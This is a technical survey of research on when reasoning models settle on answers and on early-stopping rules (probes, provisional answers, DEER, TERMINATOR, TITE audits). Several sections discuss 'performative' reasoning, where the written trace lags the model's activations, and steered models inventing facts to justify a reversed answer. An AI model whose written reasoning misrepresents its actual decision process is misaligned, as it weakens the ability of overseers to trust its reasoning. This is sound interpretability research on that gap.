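A model may not have settled on an answer even if a probe predicts it, the model gives it when interrupted, or the reasoning text states it, because later reasoning may still change the answer. Suppose the correct option on a multiple-choice question is C. After one paragraph, the model has only listed the options, but a probe predicts B and the model answers B when interrupted. After ten paragraphs, the model writes that B is right. It then finds a mistake and finishes with C, so it had not settled on B at either point.

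Papers on this subject often look for the point at which a model "commits" to an answer, but they define that point in incompatible ways. The invented trace from earlier has the provisional answers 99, 109, 119, 109, 119 and 119, where 109 is correct. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first correct provisional answer, which is the second one here. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, by Datta, Zhao and colleagues, uses the last change of answer, which happens at the fifth. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the answer to be correct at that checkpoint and every later one, which never happens in this trace.

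### Activations, provisional answers and text on the same traces

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested how early each kind of evidence reveals the final answer. They used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

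The first was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and classifies the weighted average of the activations. In its simplest form, it computes

αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

p = softmax(W Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ)

where hᵢ is the activation vector of token i, q and W are learned, and p contains a probability for each of the four letters. The researchers trained the probes on the opening parts of MMLU-Redux traces, cut at random points. The label was the letter the model eventually chose, right or wrong.

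The second was a provisional answer, which the paper calls a forced answer. The software closed the trace, opened an answer field and read the model's probabilities for the four letters. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and either predicted which letter the model would choose or replied "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the provisional answers predicted the final answer letter well from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU-Redux pattern performative reasoning, meaning that the model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing as if it were working it out.

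To measure this, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference between the curves' slopes at every 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Provisional answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
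| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means both methods improved at about the same rate, so the text revealed new information about as fast as the activations did. One method could still be more accurate than the other, because a constant gap between them would also give zero. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA-Diamond values are more than half of its MMLU-Redux values.

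These results suggest that when an operator can see only the trace, a rule based on its wording will stop late on recall questions. On hard questions with R1, such a rule may stop nearly as early as one based on activations.

### Why linear probes scored near chance

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. On R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the attention probe predicted the final letter with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on a single token reached 31.85%, barely above the 28.24% of an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its current answer in the activations of every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that contain it.

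That explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours the attention probe because the researchers tuned the training settings for it and reused them for the linear probe. At the lowest learning rate they tried, even the attention probe scored only about 25.5%. A score near chance can therefore result from failed training rather than from a lack of information in the activations.

The result is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' success with linear probes in 2025. Those probes only evaluated answers already in the text, which is a different task from predicting, from any token in the trace, which of four letters the model will choose.

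### Larger models reveal their answers sooner

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller Qwen models distilled from R1. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the trace, was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7B, 72% for 14B and 73% for 32B, compared with 88% for R1. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The researchers suggest that larger models have more of the answers available before reasoning, while smaller ones need the reasoning to find them.

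Larger models seem to reason more performatively, but the evidence is less clear than those averages suggest. The three middle models had similar accuracy curves, and most of the probes on the 14B model failed to decode the answer, possibly because the probes' training was unstable. The researchers left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was too hard for the small models.

The smaller models also show that a decodable answer and a provisional answer can differ. In the second half of the trace, provisional answers from the 14B and 32B models became less accurate predictors of the final letter, but the probes did not. This may be because an abrupt interruption makes a small model give whatever answer fits its current calculation.

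### Hesitation in confident traces

Performative reasoning might include false hesitation, where the model writes "wait" or "let me reconsider" while its activations indicate no doubt. To check, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark inflections, which are steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They classified an R1 trace as high-confidence if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, 215 qualified.

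R1's high-confidence traces had 0.020 inflections per step, and its other traces had 0.045. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 0.053 and 0.096. Hesitation is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. But the claim in the paper's abstract that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction is too strong. If both groups of traces were equally long, the high-confidence ones would still contain about a quarter of R1's inflections.

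The timing was even less clear. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large change in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also depended on the window length and the size of the change. A phrase of doubt may indicate that a trace is uncertain, but it doesn't reliably mark the step where the answer changes, which limits what keyword rules can do.

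### What the early-exit figures mean

Boppana and colleagues also used the attention probe for R1 to stop reasoning early. With a threshold of 95%, this saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original performance. With a threshold of 80%, it saved 50% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and again kept 97% of the performance. At that rate, a model that scores 80% with full reasoning would score 77.6% when stopped early.

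The abstract gives different savings, "up to 80%" on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. These figures must come from other thresholds, because saving 80% on MMLU-Redux requires stopping sooner than the 95% threshold does, and saving only 30% on GPQA-Diamond requires stopping later than the 80% threshold does. The paper doesn't give those thresholds, so the two operating points above are more useful for choosing a setting.

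In all these figures, the answer is the probe's predicted letter, so they don't show how accurate R1 would have been if it had answered from the shortened trace. If the answer had to be a number, a program or an essay, the model would still have to write it.

### When provisional answers stop changing

Datta and colleagues measured when answers stop changing without relying on a probe. They requested a provisional answer after every sentence and recorded the sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change is at

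t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

and everything after sentence t* + 1 leaves the provisional answer as it is.

Many changes lasted only a sentence or two before the model returned to its earlier answer. The researchers treated these as noise and also calculated a smoothed sequence, in which a new answer counts only after it has appeared several times in a row. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

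| Task | Traces with no change (unsmoothed) | Changes per trace, unsmoothed → smoothed | Tokens after the last change, unsmoothed → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 → 0.61 | 555 → 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 → 1.64 | 847 → 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 → 0.41 | 148 → 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 → 0.02 | 647 → 856 |

According to the paper, answers changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 760 matches the average of the four smoothed figures, while the unsmoothed ones average about 550. Both averages must exclude traces whose answer never changed, because counting all the tokens in those traces would make the averages much higher. The smoothed figure for choosing a tool is therefore based on about a dozen of 1,000 traces.

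Smoothing makes sense for describing the general course of a trace, but it can mislead someone designing a stopping rule. If the rule stops the model during a brief change of answer, the model returns the temporary answer. With smoothing, the researchers report that 32–67% of the reasoning on harder benchmarks came after the last change. Without smoothing, the range is 16–50%, with the lowest figure from the 2026 AIME.

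On Humanity's Last Exam, the provisional answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, but only 5.2% of the answers were correct. So in at least a third of traces, the model had the same wrong answer from start to finish.

### Random stops and trained stops

Datta and colleagues then tested two kinds of stopping rule, which they call gates. The random gate draws a number between 0 and 1 after each sentence and stops the model if the number exceeds a threshold. It ignores the trace, so it shows how much reasoning an operator could remove by chance. The other gate is a linear probe on the last token of each sentence, trained to predict whether the answer has changed for the last time. It doesn't predict the answer, so the model still has to give one.

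The researchers trained one probe for each task and a shared probe on all the tasks together. These are the results for Qwen3-4B at similar savings:

| Gate | Multiple choice: tokens saved, accuracy lost | Numeric answer: tokens saved, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40%, 4.5 points | 47%, 21.8 points |
| Probe for that task | 38%, 1.4 points | 41%, 2.6 points |
| Shared probe | 42%, 2.0 points | 42%, 7.7 points |

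The random gate did fairly well on multiple-choice questions because the model needed little reasoning to answer them. With almost no reasoning, the model's accuracy fell by only about 15 points on these questions, compared with 60 on numeric ones. When the model stopped therefore mattered much more on numeric questions, and the probes had a larger advantage there. The numeric accuracies move in steps of 1.28 points, which implies only 78 test questions, so the 2.6-point loss is a net loss of two questions.

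The paper's detailed results fit its main claim, a saving of about 500 tokens for a 2% drop in accuracy, but not its claim about larger savings. The text says the shared probe loses roughly 4% accuracy on numeric questions when it saves 1,000 tokens, but the detailed results show a loss of 7.7 points at 861 tokens saved and 19.2 points at 1,048. The shared probe also did worse than the task-specific one on multiple choice with Qwen3-8B, losing 3.9 points at a 46% saving, compared with 1.0 point at 48% for the task-specific probe.

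### From decodable to decided

These results show that an answer is often available early, but not that the model has settled on it. There are at least three other things a probe might be detecting.

A probe trained to predict the model's final answer may instead pick up the option that the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial reasoning problems in which several candidates compete. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe on the activations at that token to predict the next candidate named, and another to predict the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, not much better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy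 to decode only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

This effect probably doesn't explain the MMLU-Redux results, though. Han and colleagues used an attention probe over the whole trace of Qwen3-8B on MMLU and found that the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned. The final answer was already decodable before the trace had named any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. The two experiments used different models, tasks, probes and positions, and the researchers couldn't determine which difference reversed the result. They recommend training a second probe on the next option mentioned and checking that the final answer is still decodable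 when it differs from that option.

A probe may also detect a first impression that later reasoning could overturn. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), early signals of the final answer reflect a rough "gist" based on familiar patterns, and are less accurate than the answers the model gives without reasoning. On an easy question, the first impression is usually right and the model ends up with the same answer. A probe can then predict the final answer even if the model would have changed its mind had it found a mistake.

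The third possibility is that part of the gap between the probe and the monitor comes from the monitor's instructions. The probe had to choose a letter every time, while the monitor was told to reply "N/A" unless the text gave a clear sign. If both could guess the final answer correctly 60% of the time from an early paragraph, the probe would score 60%, but a monitor that followed its instructions would abstain and score zero. The monitor was also told not to solve the question, whereas the probe could use anything in the activations, including the model's first guess. A fairer test would make the monitor always choose a letter, or let the probe abstain when its confidence is low.

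### Calibration as a reply

Boppana and colleagues have a partial answer to these objections. Their probes for R1 are well calibrated, meaning that confidence is close to accuracy. If confident predictions are rarely wrong, later reasoning rarely overturns them. The 215 high-confidence traces are also harder to dismiss as guesses, since the probe was at least 90% confident in its answer throughout.

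But calibration measures how often predictions come true, not why. A probe could assign 95% confidence to an answer because the model nearly always reaches it by reasoning on similar questions, in which case the reasoning may still be necessary. A probe that is well calibrated on average may also be poorly calibrated when its confidence first crosses a threshold, which is when a stopping rule acts. And calibration can fail on new questions. GPT-OSS's probe was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux, where the researchers had trained it, but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

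### Provisional answers as a reply

Provisional answers are stronger evidence than a probe because the model produces them itself. On MMLU-Redux, R1 usually gave the same answer when interrupted at the start of its reasoning as when allowed to finish. Its activations therefore contained something it could turn into an answer without further reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues provide further evidence by testing whether the later text matters. In each trace, they identified the sentence that most increased the model's confidence in its answer, which they called the commitment boundary. They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The figures for later changes are somewhat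 inflated, because those runs still contained the unaltered reasoning from before the boundary.

Scalena and colleagues also disagree with Boppana and colleagues about what determines how early a model commits. In their tests, a Gemma model typically reached the boundary 13–23% of the way through its trace and GPT-OSS-20B reached it at 43–68%, and model family mattered more than task difficulty. The disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues left out every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where performative reasoning should be most common.

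Asking a model for a provisional answer forces it to give one, even if it would otherwise have kept several possibilities open, so the answer may not show whether the model has settled on it. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, two annotators examined 134 cases in which a 7B distilled Qwen model had repeatedly given the same wrong provisional answer to a maths problem. They judged that the model had settled on the answer in 24.6% of cases and hadn't converged on it in 56.7%, and they attributed the remaining 18.7% to the format of the request. In 736 of 1,500 traces from a larger test on MATH-500, the provisional answers agreed at some point, but the model later abandoned that answer. These problems were open-ended, so the results don't refute the findings on multiple-choice recall, but they show that those findings may carry over poorly to such problems.

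It is possible to avoid both a trained probe and a single forced answer by calculating the model's preference directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, did this for yes-or-no questions by comparing the log-probabilities of the two answers:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They counted the model as committed once δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and stayed on that side afterwards. In simple arithmetic tasks, Qwen3-4B committed 17 to 31 tokens before its answer became readable. The measure followed the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. But the definition depends on the rest of the trace, so it can identify a settled answer only in hindsight. These responses also revealed the answer after only about 37 to 54 tokens.

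### Evidence from changing the activations

Predicting an answer from activations doesn't show that the activations cause it. To test whether they do, researchers steer the model by adding a vector to its activations while it writes, then check whether the answer changes.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five small models that weren't trained as reasoning models. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes could predict their answers to two-option questions with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering the models along the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and more often than steering in an unrelated direction. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player.

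This is good evidence that those models sometimes chose an answer before writing reasons for it. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because Cox and colleagues tested only one. They decoded its answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them. They also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing it directly towards one option. On logic problems, where reasoning helped most, the early probes were less accurate, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.88.

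The evidence for reasoning models is stronger when they choose whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode that choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed the model's behaviour in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. These results fit Datta and colleagues' finding that tool choices almost never change during the trace. But choosing whether to use a tool is much simpler than solving a maths problem.

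No one has yet shown that an answer decodable early in a large reasoning model's trace causes the final answer, or that the reasoning in between has no effect. A stopping rule can work without that proof, because it only has to predict reliably that the answer won't change. Causation matters, though, when the rule is applied to new kinds of questions, because a probe that has learned to detect early answers on recall questions may give an equally high score to an early answer on a hard problem, where further reasoning would have corrected it.

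## Testing how much accuracy each kind of rule costs

Most accuracy figures so far come from the researchers who proposed the rule being tested, and figures from different teams often disagree, as they did for DEER. A fair comparison has to run all the rules on the same reasoning and count the resources they use in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues did this in November 2026 for ten rules, using five open models and eight benchmarks.

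### Replaying stored traces

Two runs on the same question produce different traces, so a rule can look good just because it was tested on better traces. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues had each model reason about a question once, up to 32,768 tokens, and replayed the stored trace to all the rules. At a checkpoint, the model wrote a short continuation after the end-of-thinking marker, and each rule that used a provisional answer was given as much of that text as it required. When a rule triggered a stop, the model wrote a final answer from the trace up to that point, and the replay continued for the other rules.

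Replay gives the same stopping points as live use if the rule doesn't change the trace. The comparison therefore leaves out rules that do, such as Think Token Adjustment.

A rule's token count includes the shortened trace, the final answer, and any provisional answers or scores it requests along the way. These requests can cancel out the tokens saved by stopping early. Suppose a rule requests 20 tokens after every 128 tokens of a 5,000-token trace and stops at token 4,480. It saves 520 tokens of reasoning but uses 700 on its 35 requests.

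Token counts don't measure time. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the server can always reuse its stored computation for the trace, and they don't count the work of managing that storage. A token saving in the audit may therefore not make a real service faster. In the SpecExit tests, DEER's token saving didn't make it faster.

### No reasoning, full reasoning and hindsight

Comparing a stopping rule with full reasoning shows how much accuracy the rule loses, and comparing it with no reasoning shows whether the reasoning it kept was worth the tokens. The third reference is a hindsight oracle. The model answers each question at 12 fixed budgets between 512 and 32,768 tokens, and the oracle uses the answer key to pick the smallest budget that gives a correct answer.

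On mathematics and science, the oracle scored 89.4% with gpt-oss-20b, compared with 82.4% for full reasoning. With R1-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it scored 85.3%, compared with 76.6%. It used fewer tokens in both cases. Some of this lead is luck, because the oracle gets credit if any of 12 attempts is correct. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one correct answer in 12 attempts 97% of the time. Answers taken from the same trace are far more alike than random guesses, but the oracle still overstates what a perfect stopping rule could achieve.

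### TITE, a score for accuracy and tokens together

Nguyen and colleagues combine accuracy and cost in a score called TITE (target-integrated token efficiency). Let F(c) be the share of all questions that a rule answers correctly at a cost of no more than c tokens each. For an accuracy target a, C(a) is the smallest c at which F(c) reaches a. The rule's efficiency at that target is

e(a) = min(1, C_oracle(a) / C_rule(a))

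or 0 if the rule never reaches the target. TITE is the average of e over 1,000 evenly spaced targets, which run from just above the accuracy with no reasoning up to the accuracy of the oracle.

In an invented example with five questions, the model answers one correctly (20%) without reasoning. The oracle answers four correctly (80%), using 600, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. An early stopping rule answers three correctly, using 900, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and full reasoning answers four correctly, using 3,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. A third of the targets require two correct answers, a third three, and a third four.

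| Correct answers required | Oracle's cost | Early rule: cost, efficiency | Full reasoning: cost, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000, 0.50 | 5,000, 0.20 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8,000, 0.25 | 10,000, 0.20 |
| 4 | 3,000 | never reached, 0 | 15,000, 0.20 |

The early rule has a better TITE than full reasoning (0.25 versus 0.20), even though it answers one fewer question correctly. TITE also excludes the tokens the rule uses on the two questions it gets wrong, so the score is the same whether it uses 100 or 30,000 tokens on them.

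The same thing happened in the audit. A hybrid of two rules had Gemma 4 E4B's highest TITE on mathematics and science, 0.406, but it scored only 45.8%, compared with 60.4% for full reasoning. An operator who cares about accuracy should check accuracy first and use TITE only to compare rules that lose a similar amount of it.

### Results on mathematics and science

The table groups the ten rules by the information they use. Each cell gives the average accuracy on AIME 2026, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, followed by TITE. Answer Convergence is the rule that Liu and Wang call Answer Consistency, here with a checkpoint every 128 tokens. EntroCut, a 2026 rule, stops the model when its token entropy is low.

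| What the rule reads | Rule | gpt-oss-20b | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Full reasoning | 82.4% | 76.6% |
| – | No reasoning | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| Wording | Keyword rule | 82.4%, 0.191 | 76.6%, 0.196 |
| Provisional answers | Answer Convergence | 74.1%, 0.289 | 72.1%, 0.247 |
| Provisional answers | Dynasor | 70.9%, 0.286 | 62.8%, 0.294 |
| A score the model writes | DTSR, modified | 70.4%, 0.281 | 52.3%, 0.282 |
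| Token probabilities | DEER | 77.3%, 0.381 | 72.7%, 0.362 |
| Token probabilities | EntroCut | 77.3%, 0.380 | 71.4%, 0.382 |
| Token probabilities | CoDE-Stop | 60.1%, 0.254 | 50.8%, 0.300 |
| Token probabilities and text | PUMA | 79.9%, 0.278 | 73.8%, 0.293 |
| Hidden activations | Thought Calibration | 66.1%, 0.216 | 55.3%, 0.189 |
| Hidden activations | TERMINATOR | 45.0%, 0.089 | 28.6%, 0.017 |

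The keyword rule matches the accuracy of full reasoning because it hardly ever stops the model early. Xie and colleagues designed it for ill-posed questions, but these benchmarks contain answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues also set its threshold at 25 keywords per 1,000 tokens, a density that ordinary reasoning seldom reaches. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a rule can detect a finished answer from wording.

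Among the rules that shortened the reasoning, DEER did somewhat better than Answer Convergence. It was more accurate on four of the five models, by 0.6 to 3.2 points, and had a higher TITE on all five. This supports the idea that probabilities provide useful information beyond agreement, but the advantage is small, and on Gemma the two rules were almost equal.

CoDE-Stop reads probabilities but still did worse than both agreement rules, probably in large part because of its settings. Hosseini and colleagues scaled the limit on its degeneration score to each benchmark, but Nguyen and colleagues list a single limit of 1.0, so one or two unstable checkpoints would end the trace even on a hard problem.

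The auditors also ran DTSR in an unfavourable form. They asked for the score inside the trace instead of in a separate prompt, so that the server could reuse its stored computation, and they stopped the model at a score of 80 instead of 100. Each rule ran at only one main setting, so the table can't show whether a rule lost accuracy because its signal was weak or because its threshold was loose. Telling these apart would require comparing the rules at equal risk.

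All five models are small, and the largest is gpt-oss-20b. The probes on DeepSeek-R1 suggest that larger models reach their answers sooner. If so, the same rules might reduce their accuracy less, but the audit can't be used to check this.

### Code and factual questions

For the LiveCodeBench programming problems, Nguyen and colleagues dropped Answer Convergence, Dynasor and PUMA, which would have required a whole program at each checkpoint. For the remaining rules, they used provisional answers of 100 tokens instead of 20 and lowered the thresholds by 1%.

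DEER then scored 52.8% with gpt-oss-20b, slightly above the 51.0% for full reasoning, but its TITE was only 0.074. With Qwen3.5-9B, full reasoning scored 53.0%, DEER scored 44.5%, and the modified DTSR scored 34.2%, below the 35.6% the model scored without reasoning. On four of the five models, no rule had a TITE above 0.15.

Two benchmarks tested factual accuracy. TruthfulQA has multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and HaluEval has questions about whether a text contains made-up claims. Full reasoning raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 points over no reasoning. The table shows the average accuracy on the two benchmarks.

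| Rule | Qwen3.5-4B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Full reasoning | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| Answer Convergence | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| DEER | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| EntroCut | 45.9% | 56.3% |
| PUMA | 51.7% | 55.9% |
| Thought Calibration | 49.2% | 53.8% |
| TERMINATOR | 53.1% | 33.5% |

With Qwen3.5-4B, seven of the ten rules did worse than no reasoning. DEER and EntroCut lost about 6 points and used more tokens than answering directly. With R1-Qwen3-8B, the same two rules beat full reasoning by more than 2 points. An operator can't predict how a rule will do on one model from how it did on another. For questions of this kind, turning thinking off is worth trying first.

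### Why the activation rules did so badly

TERMINATOR lost between 19 and 48 points on mathematics and science, depending on the model, and Thought Calibration lost between 11 and 49. With Qwen3.5-4B, Thought Calibration scored 30.8%, below the 46.9% that the model scored without reasoning.

The teams that developed these rules reported much smaller losses. Nagle and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.7 points for TERMINATOR on Qwen3-8B, across mathematics, programming and science. Wu and colleagues found that Thought Calibration had little effect on accuracy when the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. The ranking of TERMINATOR and DEER also differed between studies. On Qwen3-8B, Nagle and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 77.9% with TERMINATOR and 61.3% with DEER. In the audit, the R1-distilled model of the same size scored 28.6% with TERMINATOR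 and 72.7% with DEER.

The auditors had to train new probes for their five models, and they used only mathematics problems, from the MATH collection and past AIME contests. Nagle and colleagues had also used programming and science questions. This difference matters, but it can't explain all of the lost accuracy. If the five benchmarks in the R1-Qwen3-8B average count equally, the three mathematics benchmarks must contribute at least 36.6 of full reasoning's 76.6 points, even with perfect science scores. TERMINATOR's total was 28.6, so it must have lost accuracy on mathematics too. A change of subject also reduced accuracy much less in the original tests, where a TERMINATOR probe trained only on MATH kept 95% accuracy on the HumanEval programming tasks while shortening the traces by a third.

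The labels may have contributed more. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for the nearest position at which the model could validly exit. This position may come before the one that TERMINATOR's original labels mark, which is where the final answer first appears in the trace. A probe trained on such positions would learn to stop earlier. Both activation rules failed mainly because they stopped too early, so a stricter threshold might have recovered some of the accuracy.

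Nagle and colleagues also had trouble retraining probes. When they trained Thought Calibration's matching probe for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, stopping early cut AIME 2025 traces to about a third of their length, but accuracy was 9.4%, compared with 88.1% for full reasoning. They also needed different thresholds for different models, about 0.88 for the two Qwen3 models and 0.997 for the two Ministral models.

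The audit's activation results are therefore poor evidence about how much information the activations contain. They are better evidence about what happens when a competent team rebuilds such a rule for a new model, as an operator would have to. DEER avoids the risk of a poor rebuild because it needs no training. Statistical calibration didn't remove that risk for Thought Calibration. The auditors set its error tolerance to 5%, but its accuracy fell by at least twice that on every model. Its statistical guarantee applies only to questions like those in the calibration set.

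### An earlier comparison, before any reasoning

Tan and colleagues had compared text with internal signals in 2025 on a harder problem: deciding before the model writes any reasoning whether it should reason at all. They gave the model a ready-made thought, such as a statement that it had finished thinking, and closed the trace. Each stopping rule then checked its signal once and chose between a direct answer and full reasoning. These are their results for the 7B distilled Qwen model on GPQA-Diamond:

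| Signal | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| None (always reason) | 47.5% | – |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 29.3% | 52% |
| Matching answers (Dynasor) | 31.3% | 43% |
| Answer probability (DEER) | 47.0% | 2% |
| Answer entropy | 48.0% | 21% |
| Activation probe | 47.0% | 3% |

FlashThink's separate model never stopped the reasoning early, so it saved nothing. Tan and colleagues conclude that internal signals are more reliable than text but unstable across models and datasets.

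The evidence for the first part is weaker than it looks in the table. DEER and the probe kept their accuracy by using full reasoning for more than 93% of the questions. The researchers picked the thresholds for the internal signals by hand, after seeing which worked best, but ran the text signals at fixed settings. When they varied the thresholds, the activation probe sometimes did worse than a random choice on the 7B model.

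Closing the trace at the start often failed to stop the 32B model from reasoning. Its "direct" answers to AIME 2025 questions averaged 13,933 tokens, 25% more than with full reasoning.

### Correct answers that later reasoning loses

Stopping early can also preserve a correct answer that the model would lose by continuing. To measure how often this happens, Nguyen and colleagues took every stop that produced a correct answer and counted how often rules that stopped later on the same trace produced a wrong one. With gpt-oss-20b, the later answer was wrong in 0.8–3.6% of cases on the three mathematics benchmarks and in 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The highest rate was 20.59%, for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, which fits that model's gains from early stopping on factual questions.

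These rates include random variation, because the model can give different answers from the same point. The auditors ran a second test on a sample of questions. They cut traces at random positions, collected eight answers at each, and fitted the closest accuracy curve that never falls. They then calculated how large the drops between earlier and later positions would be from noise alone if that curve were correct. The observed drops were larger by 1.17 percentage points on average, and by 3.56 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. So reasoning does sometimes make answers worse, but the average effect beyond noise is small.

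Caldarella and colleagues report much larger losses in models that reason only about text. They asked for an answer after every line of the trace and compared full reasoning with an oracle that stops at the first correct answer.

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | First correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
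| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

On 20–33% of the questions, the model gave the correct answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. On GPQA, this could be luck. Each question has four options, and Qwen3's traces averaged 125 lines, so a model that merely wavered between the options would have more than 100 chances to land on the correct one. Luck is less likely on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers up to 999.

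*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that such counts depend on how often the model has to answer, and describes a test that avoids this problem. The researchers took the first correct provisional answer within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, and let a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from there four times. All four continuations kept the correct answer in 348 of 379 cases, and at least two lost it in 13 cases (3.4%). This test is closer to an operator's decision about whether to continue from a given point, though correct answers that come this early probably belong to easier questions.

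Stopping sooner does not by itself prevent a model from losing a correct answer. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image-reasoning models after five identical answers in a row, the traces shrank by about half and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions that a model had right at some point but finally got wrong rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. On many of these questions, the model must have left the correct answer and repeated a wrong one five times, when it would have returned to the correct one if allowed to continue.

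The text of the trace often doesn't show such changes. Nguyen and colleagues examined 56 reversals in traces where the provisional answer kept switching between right and wrong. In 23 of them, about 40%, the trace supported the same answer before and after the reversal. This suggests that part of the instability comes from forcing the model to answer rather than from a change in its reasoning. However, the sample is small, and the annotations were drafted by a language model and then checked by people.

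### What the model does after a forced stop

Koh and colleagues had seen models keep reasoning after an inserted marker. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often this happened by searching the final answers for new thinking tags and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". They found such tags or words in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops, about a fifth of Gemma's and almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The word search is crude, since "actually" can appear in an ordinary explanation.

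The extra reasoning uses more tokens and can also lower accuracy. The auditors limited final answers to 2,048 tokens, so a model that resumed reasoning in its final answer might have run out of space before it answered the question. This would hurt the rules that stop earliest, and it may be one reason some of them were less accurate than using no reasoning on Qwen3.5-4B.

A correct answer can also follow reasoning that doesn't support it. The auditors had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well the remaining trace justified the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Across four rules, four models and four benchmarks, the score for correct answers was lower than with full reasoning in 63 of the 64 comparisons. DEER's average scores fell by 4 to 27 points, and TERMINATOR's fell by as much as 73.

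Some decline is inevitable, because a shortened trace leaves out later checks and sometimes the last steps of the derivation. Full reasoning is also an imperfect standard. When a full trace scored below 50, the most common fault was that it contradicted the final answer. The lower scores may not matter to an operator who needs only a number or a letter, but they matter more when someone will read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

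## Choosing a rule, pricing its checks and setting its threshold

The audit by Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell a weak signal from a loose threshold. Dong and colleagues separate the two by holding every rule to the same lost-correct risk and then comparing costs. An operator can run their procedure on the service's own questions:

1. Collect questions with known answers and split them into a training set and a calibration set.
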